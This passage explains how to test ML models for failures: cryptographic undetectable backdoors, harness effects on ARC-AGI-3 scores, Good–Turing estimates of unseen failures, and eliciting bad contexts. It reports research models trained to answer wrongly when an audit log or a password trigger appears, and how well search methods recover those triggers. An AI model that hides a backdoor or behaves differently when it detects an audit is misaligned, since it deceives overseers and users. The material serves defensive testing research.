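The right search could find the failures described so far, but someone who trains a model dishonestly can plant failures that cannot be found this way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all of the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

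Their first theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training method, and no efficient algorithm can detect it by running the model on inputs. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

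The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding an input on which the two differ would amount to forging a signature. This rules out guided searches as well as random ones. If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a tester running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years, on average, to find one.

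A user who inspects the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. The second theorem addresses this case for a simple kind of model, which passes its inputs through randomly chosen features and learns how to weight them. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with access to every parameter. Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove this for networks trained in the usual way, and they call the result a proof of concept.

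Both theorems assume a dishonest trainer, so they don't cover failures that arise by accident. A developer who trains a model honestly has no reason to expect failures hidden behind a signature. Planted failures also barely affect the error rate in ordinary use, because ordinary inputs would almost never trigger them. They matter when a user relies on a model from someone else and the holder of the key wants to cause an error.

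A user can also limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting it. Randomised smoothing averages the model's answers over noisy copies of an input, which prevents small changes to the input from having a large effect, whoever trained the model. This works only if the noise is large compared with the change that triggers the backdoor, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change. The user can also demand a proof that the training ran as agreed, including the choice of random numbers. Training the model a little further may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a backdoor that survives it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work, with Goldwasser as first author, on removing backdoors without detecting them.

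### One system at one date

Even a complete map would describe only the system that the tester ran. For a language model, that system includes the harness, which is the software that presents the task, passes on the model's answers and determines what information is available to the model between steps. The harness can affect the results more than the model's own settings do.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize reports the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

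| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but these came from different effort settings. At high effort, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. The effort setting made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter, so a tester who used only the Provider Adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters.

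GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model improved when its harness retained reasoning and condensed conversations. It solved all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

People can easily leave out such differences when they repeat a score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7%.

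The remedy is to treat the harness as another axis of the map. ARC Prize now reports both results, labelled separately. But developers often change models, harnesses and settings, and each change can move the edge of the reliable region. Rerunning the old tests shows whether known failures have returned or disappeared, but finding any new kinds of failure requires a new search.

A map can also be wrong if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) produced this behaviour in *ContextBench* by training a model to answer science questions incorrectly whenever a system log suggested an audit.

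### Estimating what remains within a stated domain

Nobody can show that a map contains every failure, but a tester can make a more limited claim about a stated set of inputs. A certificate is a proof of such a claim, usually for a small set or a small model. For larger sets, a tester can estimate how much the tests have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many insect species in a forest are missing from their sample.

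Suppose a tester runs 10,000 random tests and sorts the failures into types, such as "reads a slanted 7 as a 1". Twelve of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new type is

U ≈ f₁/n = 12/10,000 = 0.12%,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ the number of types seen once.

The formula follows from a short calculation. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random test shows type i. The last of n tests reveals a new type if it shows one that the other n − 1 tests missed. The chance of this is

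Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, summed over all types.

A type appears exactly once if one of the n tests shows it and the others don't, so the expected number of such types is

Σ n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is n times the chance above, so dividing f₁, the number of types seen once, by n gives that chance on average. Correct answers count as one more type, but they appear thousands of times, so they don't affect f₁.

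The estimate of 0.12% is the total share of inputs that belong to failure types not yet seen. If the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the tests, about 1,200 in a million would cause a type of failure that testing had never revealed. Twelve is a small count, so the true share could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large. If the tests produced no failures, the formula would give zero, and the tester should use the 3/n bound instead.

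A related formula estimates the number of unseen types as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. In the example, f₁ is 12 and f₂ is 6, so the estimate is 144/12, or 12 unseen types.

Böhme tried these estimates on a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. The fuzzer ran for a week on a widely used image-reading program. Each path through that program's code counted as a type, and a path that ended in a crash counted separately from one that didn't.

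After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was less than one in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and any crash would have been a new type, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the Good–Turing estimate for this purpose.

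The estimated number of paths was less reliable. After 12 hours, the formula implied a total of about 6,370, and after 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had risen to 5,408. The 24-hour estimate was therefore too low by at least 190 paths, although it implied that the search was already 98% complete.

### The limits of the estimate

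The estimate applies only to inputs that the generator can produce, as Böhme notes about the fuzzer. A tester who rotates and dims scans of digits can estimate how many failures of that sort remain, but learns nothing about the 4 that a pixel search turned into a 9. Similarly, millions of ordinary games of Go could give a very low estimate for KataGo if none of them contained the adversary's rings.

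How complete the testing looks also depends on how the tester sorts the failures. A person might put all the rings of stones that KataGo lost into one type, and then a new ring would not count as a discovery. But a network that had learned to handle one ring still lost to others, so for the developer they were separate problems. When types are broader, usually fewer of them appear only once, which makes the testing look more complete.

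Guided search causes a more basic problem, because the calculation above assumes that the order of the tests doesn't matter. This holds for random tests, but in a guided search the later tests depend on what the earlier ones found. Suppose a search finds a failure on its 50th test and uses its remaining 9,950 tests to try variations of it. If they all produce the same type of failure, no type appears only once, so the estimate is zero. But the search concentrated on one failure, so this estimate gives no reason to think that other types are rare.

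Basing the estimate on a search's archive can cause the opposite error. DeepJanus, for example, keeps only failures that differ enough from those it has already stored. If each stored failure counted as its own type, every type would appear exactly once, and the estimated chance of finding a new type would be 100%.

In practice, the estimate can still work when the search is adaptive. Böhme's fuzzer built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new paths, and he found that the estimates were fairly accurate and improved with more inputs. But his forecasts missed one sudden jump in coverage. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

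An adversary's training can advance just as suddenly, and testers most need to anticipate these breakthroughs. As with failure rates, it is safer to use guided search to find failures and a separate random sample from the operational profile to estimate what remains.

### Using the model to find its own failures

A tester has limited ideas about where to search, but the model may contain information about where it would fail. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, propose trying to extract this information. They imagine a language model that behaves well in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would behave badly, for example by deliberately ignoring a security flaw. They want a method that starts from the first context and produces the second.

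The proposal's great practical advantage is that the tester can check the result by giving the model the new context and reading its reply, without relying on the model to be honest about itself. Irving and colleagues expect a solution to need the model's internal activations, and say that none of the approaches they discuss works yet. UK AISI lists the problem as open and suggests that a solution could also supply training data that resembles real use more closely.

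A difficulty with the definition is that almost any language model may misbehave if someone optimises the prompt hard enough. A useful method would need to exclude such prompts and find contexts in which the model would misbehave without them. Constructing such a context may also be harder for a model than determining that one exists, though Irving and colleagues doubt that this is the main obstacle.

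Graham and colleagues built tests for this kind of method by training models to misbehave when a known trigger appears. One set of models gave wrong answers to science questions if the prompt contained a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). EPO, the more successful of the two search methods in this test, uses gradients to choose which words to replace and favours natural-sounding text. It recovered the one-word password in 5.1% of attempts, against 2.5% for GCG, an older method. Neither method recovered the longer passwords.

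The likely reason is that one word of a two-word password has no effect on its own, so nothing indicates that the search is getting closer. A vocabulary of 100,000 words gives ten billion two-word phrases to try. These triggers were far simpler than a digital signature, and no theorem guaranteed that they would be hard to find.

EPO also failed to recover the trigger of the model that answered wrongly during audits. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognise that trigger from the model's internal activations, and had EPO search for text that activated the classifier strongly. The resulting text made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. The activations therefore contained enough information to guide the search, but the researchers needed examples of the trigger to find that information. A tester looking for an unknown failure would not have those examples.

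Even a perfect method of this kind would find only failures that the model in some sense represents internally. It would probably miss KataGo's losses. KataGo seems to have lost its rings of stones because it had no general concept of a ring, so there may have been nothing for the method to extract.
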